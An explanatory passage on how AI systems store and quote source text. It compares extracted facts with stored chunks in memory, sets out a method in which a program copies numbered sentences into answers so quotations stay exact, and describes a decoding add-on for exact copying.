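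Extracted facts did much better than chunks on artificial conversations in which each planted fact was already a neat, separate statement and the questions combined several of them (81.0% against about 25%). The system with chunks was also worse at declining questions that the conversation didn't answer. Storing both kinds of record caused no detectable loss of accuracy compared with storing chunks alone, so a developer can use the extracted facts to find a passage and the original text to quote it.

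Having the original text in storage doesn't guarantee an accurate quotation if the model then retypes it, since a long passage gives it many chances to slip. A program can avoid this risk:

1. The developer stores each document unchanged, along with its author, title and date, and numbers its sentences.
2. The model reads the text and returns the numbers of the sentences it wants to quote.
3. The program copies those sentences from storage into the answer and adds the source.

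The model can still choose the wrong sentences or leave out a necessary one, so somebody must check that the quotation supports the claim. But the model cannot change a date or credit the words to somebody else. Haque and colleagues also recommend leaving exact output to ordinary programs.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues offer a compromise for models that mix quotation with their own text. Their add-on, CopyGen, selects a candidate passage from the source, checks each token against the model's predictions, and keeps the passage up to the first token that fails. It raised the average rate of exact copying in three small models from 51.9% to 70.3% and made them about 15 times faster. It is less reliable than copying numbered sentences because what it copies and where it stops still depend on the model's predictions.

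A program that copies quotations is only as accurate as the text it copies from. If the developer had stored the Boston Gazette's version of John Adams's letter, the program would quote him as writing "Fourth day" every time.
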